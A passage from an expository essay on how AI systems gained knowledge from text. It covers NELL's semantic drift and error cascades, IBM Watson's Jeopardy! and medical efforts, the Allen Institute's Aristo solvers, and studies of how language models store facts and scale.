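A candidate found by c promoted patterns scored 1 − 0.5^c, which is the earlier formula with p set at one half. NELL promoted any candidate that scored above 0.9, which took at least four patterns, since three give only 0.875. It could also promote a lower-scoring candidate if a different component had proposed it as well.

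Mitchell shows how quickly such a loop goes wrong if nothing restrains it. A program starts with Paris, Pittsburgh, Seattle and Montpelier as examples of cities. It learns the patterns "mayor of X" and "live in X", which lead it to San Francisco and Berlin but also to "denial", because the phrase "live in denial" fits the second pattern. From "denial" it learns the pattern "traits such as X", and it soon lists anxiety and selfishness as cities. This problem, called semantic drift, gets worse with every round.

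NELL's main defence was what its developers called coupling, which means training many learners together under rules that link their results. Some rules applied to categories. If "emotion" and "city" are mutually exclusive and NELL has already classified denial as an emotion, it can't also accept denial as a city. Cities also serve as negative examples for "emotion", which helps NELL reject patterns that are too general. Other rules applied to relations. In a candidate for "X plays for Y", X had to be an athlete and Y a team.

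NELL also compared different kinds of evidence about the same phrase. One component used the surrounding words, another used lists and tables on web pages, and a third used the phrase's spelling, such as the ending "-ism" for art movements. If two components each make a certain mistake 10 percent of the time, independently of each other, both will make it only 1 percent of the time. More than half of the promoted assertions had support from more than one component.

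A fourth component looked for rules in the knowledge base, for example that an athlete in the NBA probably plays basketball. People spent a few minutes every ten rounds checking these rules and approved 92 percent of them. One rejected rule would have given New York as the location of certain blogs from media companies.

### Internet cookies as baked goods

None of these defences prevented the best-known failure. NELL was at first very accurate about pies, breads and cakes, but then it classified "Internet cookies" as a baked good. Because it had read "I deleted my Internet cookies", it inferred from "I deleted my files" that files were probably baked goods too. Engadget's *NELL machine learning system could easily beat you at Trivial Pursuit* (2010) repeated Mitchell's remark to the *New York Times* that the first error had started a "whole avalanche" of others.

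Carlson and colleagues traced a similar case through NELL's components. Because NELL had classified "cookies" as a baked good, it learned the pattern "X are enabled in", which people use when writing about web browsers. The pattern led it to "persistent cookies", a kind of file that websites store on a computer. The spelling component, meant as an independent check, had learned that phrases ending in "cookies" are baked goods, so it classified this one the same way. Both components made the same mistake for the same reason, so the calculation that turns 10 percent into 1 percent no longer applied.

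A rule that computer files are not baked goods could have stopped the error if NELL's knowledge base had already recorded Internet cookies as files, but it apparently held too little about either subject for the rule to work. Lenat would have recognized the problem of a program lacking the general knowledge to reject an absurd reading. In the first version of NELL, a promoted assertion stayed in the knowledge base permanently and kept serving as a training example.

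Carnegie Mellon University's 2010 news item *NELL* reports that staff had to step in, and began spending a few minutes every two weeks looking for errors to correct before restarting the program.

A program can't easily find such errors by itself, because it can measure whether its components agree but not whether they are right. Mitchell and his colleagues found a partial solution. Suppose two classifiers have error rates e₁ and e₂ and make their errors independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

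a₁₂ = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) + e₁e₂

Three classifiers form three pairs and so give three such equations, which is enough to solve for the three error rates without anyone checking an answer. If the error rates are 10, 20 and 30 percent, for example, the pairs will agree 74, 66 and 62 percent of the time, and the error rates can be calculated from those figures. Errors like the cookie mistake break the assumption of independence, because two classifiers that are wrong together agree, which makes both look right. *Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) reports that a version allowing for some shared errors estimated accuracy to within one percentage point on average for 15 of NELL's categories, but NELL did not yet use the method.

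### NELL's growth and accuracy

After 67 days, NELL had promoted 242,453 assertions with an estimated precision of 74 percent. Carlson and colleagues divided the run into three equal parts and had people judge 100 assertions from each. In each row, the last figure is the product of the first two.

| Rounds | New assertions | Estimated precision | Correct new assertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | About 79,700 |
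| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | About 55,300 |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | About 43,400 |

The last column approximates r(K) in the growth equation, the rate at which a system adds correct assertions by reading. It fell by almost half as the knowledge base grew. With samples of 100, each percentage could be off by several points, but not by enough to explain a drop from 90 to 57.

Carlson and colleagues gave two reasons for the decline: NELL found the easiest facts first, and its mistakes led to further mistakes. The data can't separate the two effects, which matters because better coupling might stop errors from spreading, but every system that relies on repetition will run out of easy facts. Results also varied by category. Precision for card games fell from 40 percent to zero as spam from online casinos filled the category with phrases like "deposit casino bonuses free online list". Precision for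 cities was above 90 percent in two of the three periods, but the number of new cities NELL found dropped from 4,311 to 1,002.

NELL kept running for years while its developers added components and relations. The high-confidence column below counts assertions that either one component rated at 0.9 or above or several components proposed, which is close to the 2010 rule for promotion.

| Date | All assertions, including weak candidates | High-confidence assertions |
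|---|---|---|
| After 67 days, 2010 | | 242,000 |
| October 2010 | | Nearly 440,000 |
| October 2012 | 15 million | About 350,000 |
| July 2017 | 117 million | 3.81 million |
| October 2017 | About 120 million | 3.97 million |

People usually quote the figure of 120 million assertions, which Mitchell and colleagues still gave in 2018, but only about 3 percent of those had high confidence. The apparent fall between 2010 and 2012 may come from a change in counting or later versions' ability to delete assertions.

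By July 2017 NELL had completed 1,064 rounds, gaining an average of about 3,600 high-confidence assertions per round. The average in the first 67 days was about 3,700, so the yield per round had barely changed even though the knowledge base had grown almost 16-fold. Rounds had also lengthened from one day to about two and a half. After 2012 the pace rose to more than 700,000 high-confidence assertions a year, but the developers also added new ways of reading during that period, and the pace was still well below that of the first two months.

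Mitchell and colleagues explained that each new assertion is naturally harder to add than the last. NELL found common emotions such as "gladness" and "loneliness" early, while its later finds were terms like "cavilingness" and "incredible lightness". It had found most of the world's countries within a few hundred rounds, but it kept searching because it could not detect when the list was complete. Part of its later growth came from new relations, such as which athlete injured which body part, for which there were still easy facts to find.

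NELL also needed human help beyond its starting examples. In the first 802 rounds, people marked 85,088 of its assertions as wrong, or almost 50 a day. Most of the corrections came at first from project members, and later from visitors to its website and followers on Twitter. A dozen starting examples for each of its 754 categories and relations would total about 9,000, so people supplied roughly nine corrections for every example.

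Mitchell and colleagues did find that NELL became better at reading. They retrained it on its knowledge base as it stood at 12 points between 2010 and 2016, and had each retrained version extract facts from the web. People judged about 11,000 of the results, leaving out any on which NELL had received corrections. Mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a program puts its correct answers near the top of its list, rose from about 0.30 to 0.55. NELL was still running when they published these results in May 2018.

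This is some of the best evidence for Lenat's mechanism, because it compares knowledge bases of different sizes on largely the same task, although the last two tests used newer web pages. It suggests that NELL's reading improved as its knowledge grew. However, the later knowledge bases also reflected tens of thousands of corrections. The test covered only the 1,000 most confident results for each category or relation, so it measured NELL's accuracy but not whether NELL was finding more. The score also nearly doubled while the number of high-confidence assertions grew about tenfold, but exponential growth would need the yield of reading to rise in proportion to the knowledge base.

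Google's Knowledge Vault, which its developers described in 2014, shows how much of the growth could come from scale alone. It collected 1.6 billion candidate facts from the web and rated about 271 million of them at least 90 percent likely to be true, some 70 times as many as NELL's high-confidence assertions in 2017. Google had far more text and computing power than Carnegie Mellon. It also started from Freebase, a large database that people had helped to build, and used it both to train the extraction programs and to judge whether new facts were plausible. Existing knowledge clearly helped within this one large project, but the result doesn't show that each addition made the next one easier.

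### The Carnegie Mellon test of background knowledge

From 2012 to 2017, Mitchell's group set out to test the central assumption of Lenat's forecast, that a very large store of general knowledge makes a program much better at understanding text. The work was part of DEFT, the DARPA program that followed Machine Reading. *Never-Ending Learning for Deep Understanding of Natural Language* (2017) is Carnegie Mellon University's final report on the work to the US Air Force.

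NELL's usual method, which Mitchell's group called macro-reading, could not test this properly because it never had to understand any particular sentence. Micro-reading means extracting the facts from one sentence that may be their only source, such as "Gates, Microsoft's founder, announced yesterday that he will step down next month as CEO." The group built a second system, micro-NELL, to do this with help from the knowledge NELL had collected.

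Facts that a program already knows could help it interpret new text. In "Mary caught the butterfly with the spots", the spots belong to the butterfly, but in "Mary caught the butterfly with the net", the net belongs to Mary. The two sentences have the same grammar, so a reader needs to know something about butterflies and nets to interpret them correctly. Similarly, if a program knows that Pittsburgh is a place, mayor is a political office and Peduto is a person, it can work out from "Pittsburgh mayor Peduto" that Peduto is the mayor of Pittsburgh.

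The report covers many components. These four bear most closely on the size of the effect:

| Task | Use of background knowledge | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what "with the spots" belongs to | Facts from NELL and other sources | Better than existing methods, no figure |
| Turning sentences into logic | Prefers readings that agree with the knowledge base | Strong on one standard test and equal to the best on another, no figure |
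| Finding people, things and events in text | A neural network looks up facts and decides how much weight to give them | Better than the previous best, no figure |
| Working out who did what in a sentence | None described | 5.7 points better than the previous best |

Joining two neural networks produced the one precise gain, 5.7 points on a 100-point scale that combines precision and completeness. The report gives no figure for how much background knowledge improved reading, and the comparisons with earlier methods don't isolate that effect because the new programs also differed from the old ones in design.

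The evidence therefore supports the direction of the effect much better than its size. Mitchell's group considered it "strong support" for the view that understanding text requires broad background knowledge, and it's hard to see how a program could handle the example of Mary's butterfly without any. But the forecast of acceleration also depends on how much each addition of knowledge improves reading. Suppose a program reads 5 percent better with NELL's 120 million assertions than with none. If most of that useful gain came from the first million, adding another 120 million would achieve very little. The report contains no test of micro-NELL with different amounts of knowledge.

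Preferring readings that agree with existing knowledge helps least with new facts, a limit it shares with Clark and Harrison's biology program. It can even make errors more likely when a sentence reports something surprising.

The report also doesn't measure the other half of the loop, in which better reading of single sentences would enlarge the knowledge base and so improve reading again. Relying on that feedback would have been risky because NELL had trouble recording when a fact was true, so it could store who was president without the dates, and it had no reliable way to tell whether a claim repeated on many pages was correct. The group named these among the hardest problems it had left.

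By 2017 the group had shifted towards neural networks. It found deep networks "particularly attractive" because they worked well and a single network could learn many steps of reading together. It still planned to give them knowledge from NELL and similar collections, and listed how best to do so as an open question.

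## Watson and Aristo, which combined many methods

The teams behind IBM's Watson and the Allen Institute's Aristo had a more practical aim than Mitchell's group. They wanted to get as many questions right as possible, using any method that worked. Each system seemed to improve suddenly, Watson when it beat two champions at *Jeopardy!* in February 2011 and Aristo when it scored over 90 percent on part of a school science exam in 2019. Both teams tested their systems on questions that were new to both the researchers and the systems, so the results help show where the sudden gains were.

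### How Watson answered a clue

A *Jeopardy!* contestant has a few seconds to buzz in and loses money for a wrong answer. Watson therefore needed an answer and a good estimate of how likely it was to be right. Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010), in *Building Watson*, describe the process, which had five main stages:

1. Work out what kind of thing the clue asks for, such as an explorer or a country, and pick out names, dates and relations.
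2. Search a stored collection of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news and literature for several hundred candidate answers.
3. Use quick checks to choose about 100 candidates for closer study.
4. Look for passages that mention each of these, and run more than 50 scoring programs on the evidence.
5. Combine the scores into a confidence for each candidate, and buzz in if the highest is high enough.

Watson's search stage put the right answer among the top 250 candidates for about 85 percent of clues. This limited Watson's accuracy, because it could not recover an answer that the search had missed.

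In *Engineering Challenges in Building Watson*, Welty gives an example of why the team wanted so many scorers. The clue is that in May 1898 Portugal celebrated the 400th anniversary of an explorer's arrival in India, and Watson has to name the explorer. A sentence about someone called Gary, who arrived in India in May after celebrating an anniversary in Portugal, shares nearly all the clue's keywords, while one about Vasco da Gama landing at Kappad Beach on 27 May 1498 shares almost none. To choose da Gama, Watson needs one scorer to subtract 400 from 1898, another to find Kappad Beach in a geographical database, and a third to treat "landed in" as a paraphrase of "arrival in".

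Watson learned how much to trust each scorer from 25,000 old clues with known answers. If x₁, x₂ and so on are a candidate's scores, and β₁, β₂ and so on are the learned weights, the total evidence is

E = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

and the confidence is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−E)). A total of 0 gives a confidence of 50 percent, and a total of 2 gives 88 percent. Murdock and Tesauro, in *Statistical Approaches to Question Answering in Watson*, report that the team also tried neural networks and decision trees for this step, but that this simpler formula worked best.

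Watson weighed evidence instead of applying strict rules, so it could give answers that no person would. Its best-known mistake was "Toronto", in the category "U.S. Cities". Gianchandani (2011), in *Watson's Lead Developer*, reports the explanation of project leader David Ferrucci. Watson had learned that categories are a poor guide to answers, and its confidence in Toronto was only 14 percent, but the rules of the final round required it to answer. The team had tried strict filters earlier. One required the answer in a category about months to be one of the usual twelve, which made Watson miss a clue about Ramadan.

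### What the knowledge bases contributed

Watson could look up the answer in a database for fewer than 2 percent of clues. Ferrucci and colleagues found 2,500 kinds of answer in a sample of 20,000 clues, and the 200 most common covered less than half of the sample. Building a special database for each kind would have taken enormous effort for little return. IBM (2009) stated its policy on a slide: "We do NOT try to build a formal model of the world".

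Hand-built resources were more useful as evidence about candidates that Watson had found in text. A scorer that used geographical data raised accuracy by 1.9 points on the questions it applied to. Text sometimes had to fill gaps in these resources. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci 2010), a set of slides, gives the example of a clue asking for the liquid around a cell's nucleus. Watson had a passage calling cytoplasm a fluid, and it accepted cytoplasm as a liquid because it had learned from text that a fluid is a liquid. Unlike Cyc's builders, the team did not impose one ontology on the whole system. Each component kept its own categories, and the learned weights resolved any conflicts.

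No single method or store of knowledge accounts for Watson's success. *Tools and Methods for Building Watson* (Brown, Epstein and colleagues, 2013) reports that the full system answered 71.1 percent of 3,508 unseen clues correctly, and still answered 50.0 percent correctly with all 50 evidence scorers removed. Removing any single scorer lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Together, the 16 scorers that checked whether a candidate answer was the right kind of thing added nearly five points.

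### The curves before the contest

From 2007 to 2010 the team plotted precision against the share of clues that Watson chose to answer, and drew a new curve every three to seven months. The baseline was PIQUANT, an older IBM system. These are the main figures that the team reported for points on or near those curves:

| Date | Correct, answering every clue | Correct, answering the 70% with the highest confidence |
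|---|---|---|
| December 2006, PIQUANT | 13% | |
| September 2008 | Over 50% | |
| End of 2008 | | About 70% |
| 2010 | | About 85% |
| Finished system | 71% | |

The gain was much smaller on TREC, the test that other researchers were already using, than on *Jeopardy!* clues, where the first two rows look like a discontinuity. Four people had worked on PIQUANT for six years, which comes to about two points a year on the clues. By AI Impacts' formula, reaching 50 percent less than two years later is a jump of about 15 years. But IBM had designed PIQUANT for TREC and spent only four weeks adapting it to the quiz. On TREC's simpler questions, PIQUANT and a system from Carnegie Mellon both scored below 50 percent. Watson's software, adapted to that test, scored just over 60 percent in 2008 and 67 percent in 2010.

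Any jump came more than two years before the broadcast. Ferrucci and colleagues wrote in 2010 that after "some early jumps", progress had been "incremental but steady" and had recently slowed. Much of the work was finding and fixing particular mistakes. For example, when Watson named President Bush as a foreigner who addressed Congress in 1824, the team added a scorer for dates, which favoured Lafayette.

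Speed had more of a threshold, because Watson could not play at all if it answered too slowly. At the end of 2008 it needed two hours per clue on one processor. The team then spread the work over 2,880 processor cores and cut the time to about three seconds, which made Watson fast enough to compete but did not improve its answers.

The public surprise is hard to measure, but Scientific American's *Paging Dr. Watson* gives a small indication from an informal poll of 26 of the magazine's staff. Half picked Watson to win, by margins of $5,000 to $25,000, and it won by more than $53,000. Those who picked Watson were therefore less surprised by the win than by its size, which also depended on betting and on how fast Watson could press the buzzer. People who had read the team's 2010 article already knew that Watson was winning 64 percent of its practice games against former contestants.

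IBM's forecast was good. Ferrucci (2013) recalls that a study at the end of 2006 put the goal three to five years away, and the team reached it in about four. Unlike Lenat, the team was forecasting how long its own engineering would take, and it had a fixed test and a baseline score. The forecast did not depend on the system teaching itself. About two dozen researchers ran more than 7,000 experiments to produce the improvement.

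### Watson in medicine

Forecasts of what Watson would do next turned out much worse. IEEE Spectrum's *IBM's Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday* reports that AI experts thought Watson's win even more extraordinary than the 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov by Deep Blue, an earlier IBM computer. Doctors soon began imagining uses for Watson. Eliot Siegel, a radiologist in Baltimore, suggested that 2011 might be the year AI finally gained "real traction" in medicine.

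IBM had already tried the *Jeopardy!* system, unchanged, on 188 diagnosis questions from a doctors' quiz. After the contest, the company set out to build a medical adviser that would weigh a patient's symptoms, history and drugs, request missing facts and show its evidence. The journal CMAJ reported that cancer specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York were training Watson to recommend lung cancer treatments. Next Avenue's *Could a Computer Be Better Than Your Doctor?* cited a University of North Carolina result in which Watson agreed with human experts on 99 percent of 1,000 cancer cases. Agreement with experts is a weak test of a system meant to improve on them, and it doesn't show whether patients did better.

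The business never met these hopes. MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson-based adviser, according to a University of Texas audit, and shelved it without using it to treat patients. In 2022 IBM sold most of its Watson Health business to an investment firm. IBM kept the Watson name, and since 2023 it has sold tools for language models under the name watsonx.

One reason for the failure is probably that a patient is very unlike a quiz clue. Watson's core method was to match a question with passages containing possible answers. Lally, Bagchi and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *WatsonPaths* that some important applications don't involve questions of this kind, and worked on extending the system to whole scenarios. Watson also needed tens of thousands of past quiz questions with agreed answers to learn its weights, and hospitals have no equally tidy record of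 which treatment was right. Much of what produced Watson's high score on *Jeopardy!* was specific to the quiz.

Murdock and Tesauro's broader forecast has held up better. Soon after the contest, they thought it plausible that computers could beat people at almost any factual question-answering task within a decade, and that progress in language processing might be accelerating. They also expected such systems to draw on vast structured knowledge bases, but much of the later improvement came from language models that didn't use them.

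### Aristo's eight solvers

The Allen Institute started Aristo in 2013, after concluding that Project Halo's methods of entering knowledge by hand would not scale. Aristo had to take questions exactly as written and get most of its knowledge automatically. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) describes the version that passed. Eight programs, called solvers, each rated every answer option, and a formula much like Watson's combined their ratings. One solver, which handled only questions about how increasing or decreasing one quantity affects another, made little difference to the total score, so Clark and colleagues left it out of the results.

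The table gives the percentage each of the others got right. The New York Regents exams are state school tests, and the 12th-grade one covers biology. ARC-Challenge is a set of school science questions that the first two solvers both got wrong.

| Solver | Method published | How it chooses an answer | Grade 8 (119 questions) | Grade 12 (632) | ARC-Challenge (1,172) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR | 2016 | Searches for a sentence that states it | 66.6 | 41.2 | |
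| PMI | 2016 | Counts how often its words occur near the question's | 69.1 | 47.0 | |
| ACME | 2017 | Links it to the question through scientific terms | 67.7 | 41.6 | 20.4 |
| TupleInference | 2017 | Connects extracted facts into a chain of support | 61.4 | 35.4 | 23.7 |
| Multee | 2019 | Judges whether several sentences together imply it | 68.9 | 56.0 | 37.4 |
| AristoBERT | 2018 (BERT) | Uses Google's language model BERT | 86.6 | 75.5 | 57.6 |
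| AristoRoBERTa | 2019 (RoBERTa) | Uses Facebook's improved version of BERT | 88.2 | 82.3 | 64.6 |
| All combined | 2019 | Weighs the solvers' ratings | 91.6 | 83.5 | 64.3 |

TupleInference was the solver closest to a knowledge base. It used 263,000 triples from open information extraction, the method behind TextRunner, and added more for each question. It scored lowest of the seven solvers on both Regents tests, and slightly below the 25 percent expected from guessing on ARC-Challenge.

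Google and Facebook had already trained the language models on large amounts of general text. Aristo's team trained them further on about 88,000 English comprehension questions from Chinese schools, and then on about 9,000 science questions. For each exam question, the team also gave the model up to ten sentences that the IR solver had found, so the new solvers still used the older search method.

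On the 8th-grade test, the best older solver got about 82 of the 119 questions right (69 percent), the language-model solver AristoRoBERTa got 105, and the full system got 109. All the other solvers together added four questions to AristoRoBERTa's score. They added eight out of 632 on the 12th-grade test and made the ARC-Challenge result very slightly worse. Clark and colleagues give no score for the five older solvers combined. Together they would probably have beaten the best one alone, so the language models' contribution is likely somewhat less than the full gap between 82 and 105.

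These scores cover only multiple-choice questions without diagrams. Most of the exam's written-answer questions involve a diagram, and Aristo could not attempt those. The result seems solid within these limits. Aristo scored 93 percent on the 8th-grade exams from 2017 to 2019, which did not exist when the project began. A version given only the answer options scored 38 percent.

The system also had odd weaknesses. AristoRoBERTa correctly answered that the condition of the air outdoors is called weather, but when researchers added four more options, it chose "gradient". After further training on eight-option questions, it scored 59.5 percent across the eight-option versions of all the tests, compared with 69.1 percent on the four-option originals.

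### One project's jump and the field's

Clark and colleagues describe accuracy on the task as rising from roughly 60 percent to over 90 in three years. The exact figures are 59.3 percent in 2016 and 91.6 percent in 2019, but the first was the best score in an open competition that used different questions. On the 2019 test, even Aristo's simple word-counting solver got 69 percent, so the rise on a single test was probably closer to 20 points than to 30.

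Most of the improvement still came abruptly. On the 8th-grade test, the older solvers had made no progress when judged one at a time, since the 2019 solver did no better than word counting. Because the earlier rate of progress was about zero, AI Impacts' formula gives no meaningful figure for the jump. On the harder 12th-grade test, Multee had improved on word counting by nine points, and the two language models then added another 26.

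The comprehension questions from Chinese schools are a useful check on progress across the field, because many groups reported scores on them. When researchers published the questions in 2017, a leading program got about 43 percent right. The best score reached 53 percent by the spring of 2018. OpenAI's first GPT model raised it to 59 percent that June, BERT later got 72 percent, and RoBERTa got 83 percent in July 2019. Progress sped up, from about 10 points in the first year to 30 in the next 16 months, but it came in several published steps. Aristo's scores rose more abruptly because the team adopted the new method when it was already strong.

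In 2019, language models were making the same gains on many tests that Aristo made on science exams, and anyone following them could have guessed that science exams would be next. Someone who watched only Aristo could have concluded that the program had suddenly begun to understand science. Watson, by contrast, used mostly known methods, and the sudden change in 2011 was in how many people were paying attention.

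The Aristo team moved on to other problems, such as getting programs to explain their answers, while other researchers adopted its questions as a standard test for language models. In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4, a general model with no solvers built specifically for science, scored 96 percent on ARC-Challenge, where Aristo had scored 64.

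## How language models learned from text without a hand-built base

GPT-4 and the models behind Aristo's best scores got their knowledge from text, as Lenat had wanted Cyc to, but nobody entered a base of common sense for them first. A language model begins with random weights. Its training needs no ontology, parser or labelled examples, because the text already contains the right answers. The training program hides the next word, the model predicts it, and the program compares the prediction with what the author wrote. (BERT and RoBERTa learned by filling in gaps instead, which works in much the same way.)

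### One fact, from text to answer

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people, so that no model could know the facts from anywhere else. One biography begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." After the word "on", the model gives a probability to every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. The penalty for the prediction, called the loss, is

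loss = −ln(probability given to the token that actually follows)

A model that can predict only that a month comes next might give October a probability of one in twelve, for a loss of about 2.5. If it gives October a probability of 90 percent, the loss is about 0.1. The training program then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make October more likely, and moves on to other text. Training needs no separate step to store the birthday, which ends up in the weights because it improves the model's prediction of the sentence.

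*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tracks this process in a small model trained on similar biographies. The model quickly learned which answers were common overall. It then learned almost nothing about any particular person for a long period, which lasted longer when the biographies covered more people. It began to learn who was born when only after this period.

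During the flat stretch, the model was developing a way to look people up. In a trained model, an early layer combines the parts of a name. Middle layers act roughly like a lookup table, supplying what the model has stored under that name, and a late layer selects the detail needed to continue the sentence. Until this mechanism exists, the correction after a wrong guess mostly affects irrelevant words and barely reaches the name. To test this explanation, Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model using attention patterns from a finished one. These patterns determine which earlier words the model uses, and with them in place the flat stretch disappeared.

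This supports part of Lenat's argument, since the model had to learn something else before it could learn facts from the text. But it needed a way to connect names to details, not a store of common sense, and it learned to make those connections from the same sentences that contained the facts.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked how a larger model learned individual facts. They resumed training OLMo, an open language model, from saved copies and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. In one version, the same passage appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart. Each appearance immediately made the right words more probable, and the gain then faded as the model trained on other text. Some of each gain remained at the next appearance, so the probability gradually rose.

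The model's answers can still change abruptly. If it gives October a 20 percent probability and May 25 percent, its best guess is May. After a few more mentions in the text, October may reach 30 percent, and the model's best guess changes to the correct month.

Varied wording helps a model use a fact outside the sentence in which it appeared. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, cite an earlier experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li in which adding paraphrases raised a model's memorization of biographical facts from 9.7 to 96.6 percent. Lee and colleagues then tested fuller retellings, which recast research papers, court opinions and medical cases as blog posts, textbook chapters and questions with answers. They kept the total amount of text constant. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the original and its paraphrases answered 41.7 percent of multiple-choice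 inference questions correctly. A mixture of paraphrases and retellings raised this to 49.2 percent, and retellings alone to 50.9 percent.

### How many mentions a fact needs, and how many facts fit

Allen-Zhu and Li measured storage in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Their invented people have one of 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers. The employer determines the city where the person works, so that adds nothing. Together with the choice of pronoun, the details of one life come to

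log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 × 2) ≈ 48 bits

After training on each fact 1,000 times, the models stored about two bits per parameter (adjustable weight), so the facts about one person took up about 24 parameters. After 100 repetitions, they stored about one bit per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that a well-trained model with seven billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than all the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks.

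These experiments used text that contained little except facts. When seven-eighths of the training text was instead junk, the model's capacity to store facts seen 100 times fell 20-fold, but for facts seen 1,000 times it fell only 1.3-fold. Adding a marker, much like the name of a reliable website, in front of the useful text reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one. The model learned by itself that marked text was worth storing.

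Other estimates are of the same order. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases* (2020) found that a model with 55 million parameters could store a million facts at 80 percent accuracy, and one with 160 million parameters could store seven million facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter. According to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), one group calculated that memorizing all of Wikidata, a large public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters, though longer training might reduce this.

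The number of mentions needed is similar in more natural text. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes small models that were shown invented facts during ordinary training. Their accuracy rose steeply over about the first 300 mentions and levelled off at around 1,000.

Rare facts are therefore a problem, as they were for TextRunner and NELL. Chang and colleagues found that each time the number of training steps since a fact's last mention doubles, a model loses about the same share of what it gained. They infer that if mentions are too far apart, the model forgets each one before the next arrives and never learns the fact, however long training lasts. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that a model was also more accurate when the text named people and things explicitly, so how often a fact appears isn't the only influence.

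### What more text buys

A scaling law is a formula fitted to many training runs that predicts a model's average loss from its size and the amount of text. The best-known one comes from DeepMind's work on a model called Chinchilla. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found errors in the original fit and re-estimated it as

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 ÷ N^0.3478 + 2085.43 ÷ D^0.3658

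Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The first term is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and text, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The other two shrink as the model and the text grow. For a model with ten billion parameters, the formula gives:

| Training tokens | Loss | Typical probability of the right token | Drop in loss from the row above | Drop per extra billion tokens |
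|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 2.436 | 8.8% | | |
| 100 billion | 2.175 | 11.4% | 0.261 | 0.0029 |
| 1 trillion | 2.063 | 12.7% | 0.112 | 0.00012 |
| 10 trillion | 2.014 | 13.3% | 0.048 | 0.0000054 |

Each tenfold increase in text lowers the loss by less than half as much as the previous one, and the gain from each extra token falls about 23-fold. Even with unlimited text, this model's loss would fall only to 1.978. The original runs used at most 500 billion tokens, so the last two rows are extrapolations.

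Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, show that the Chinchilla formula is inaccurate when a model is very large or very small for the amount of text it is trained on. They improve it by raising the sum of the two shrinking terms to a further power, so that increasing model size and text together helps more than their separate effects would suggest. Returns still diminish in their measurements, where the gain from an extra token falls roughly as D^−1.3, with D the number of training tokens. This is close to the D^−1.37 that the Chinchilla formula implies.

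In Lenat and Feigenbaum's 1987 forecast, the rate of learning through language started low and rose with knowledge, whereas a language model gets less from each token as training goes on. The two curves measure different things, since average loss covers grammar and style as well as facts, and the lookup experiment shows that a model can be slow to start learning facts even while its loss is falling fast. But the scaling law has no point at which a model begins to learn more from each word. Models kept improving because developers kept multiplying their size and the amount of text, which works only while there is more text to add.

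Chang and colleagues suggest that more text helps because more facts appear often enough in a larger and more varied collection for the model to retain them. Extra pages helped TextRunner in much the same way.

### Whether a model that knows more learns faster

Researchers can test the forecast on language models in a way that nobody did with Cyc, by saving copies of a model during training, teaching each copy the same new facts, and comparing the results. Chang and colleagues did this with copies trained on about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. The later copies gained no more from each mention of a new fact than the earlier ones. A model with seven billion parameters gained more than one with a billion, but developers choose a model's size before training, so this advantage can't produce a loop in which learning speeds up further learning.

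Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, found a result less favorable to the forecast. Copies of the model saved late in training learned new facts less well than early copies and forgot more of what they already knew. The researchers suggest that a model relies on a narrower part of its memory as training proceeds and keeps overwriting that part. Consistent with this, artificially activating the neglected parts improved both learning and retention. The two studies' results may differ because of the surrounding text, since Chang and colleagues continued with the model's usual training data while Kim and colleagues switched mainly to biomedical abstracts.

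Some knowledge is still much better than none. According to *Retentive or Forgetful?* (2023), models without previous training soon forgot each group of facts when the next arrived, while trained models gradually retained them through repetition. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues found that earlier training on general text effectively multiplies the data available for a later task. These results show a large benefit from the first round of training, but don't show that the benefit keeps growing.

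*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) reports that a model learned the identifiers of medical terms faster when it had already partly stored them. In the early stages, the model learned 21.1 percent of these partly stored facts per pass, compared with 9.7 percent of the others. However, this head start comes from partly knowing the same fact, while Lenat argued that knowing other facts would help. Lee and colleagues come closer to his idea, finding that background material helps a model learn a text when the model lacks the knowledge that the text assumes. Their retellings also helped larger models more and hardly helped the smallest one.

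The closest match to Lenat and Feigenbaum's argument comes from a comparison with children. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, used repeated vocabulary reports on 1,841 children between eight and 36 months old. In his model, a child's odds of saying a given word rise in proportion to

age^κ

If κ is 1, each month of hearing language counts as much as any other, and doubling a child's age doubles the odds. If κ is above 1, later experience counts for more. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while an older child may repeat "ibex" the day after a trip to the zoo. Frank's estimates for children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. At 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,500.

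Frank also trained language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. The models' values of κ clustered around 1. Each increase in data removed a constant proportion of the remaining loss, with no acceleration.

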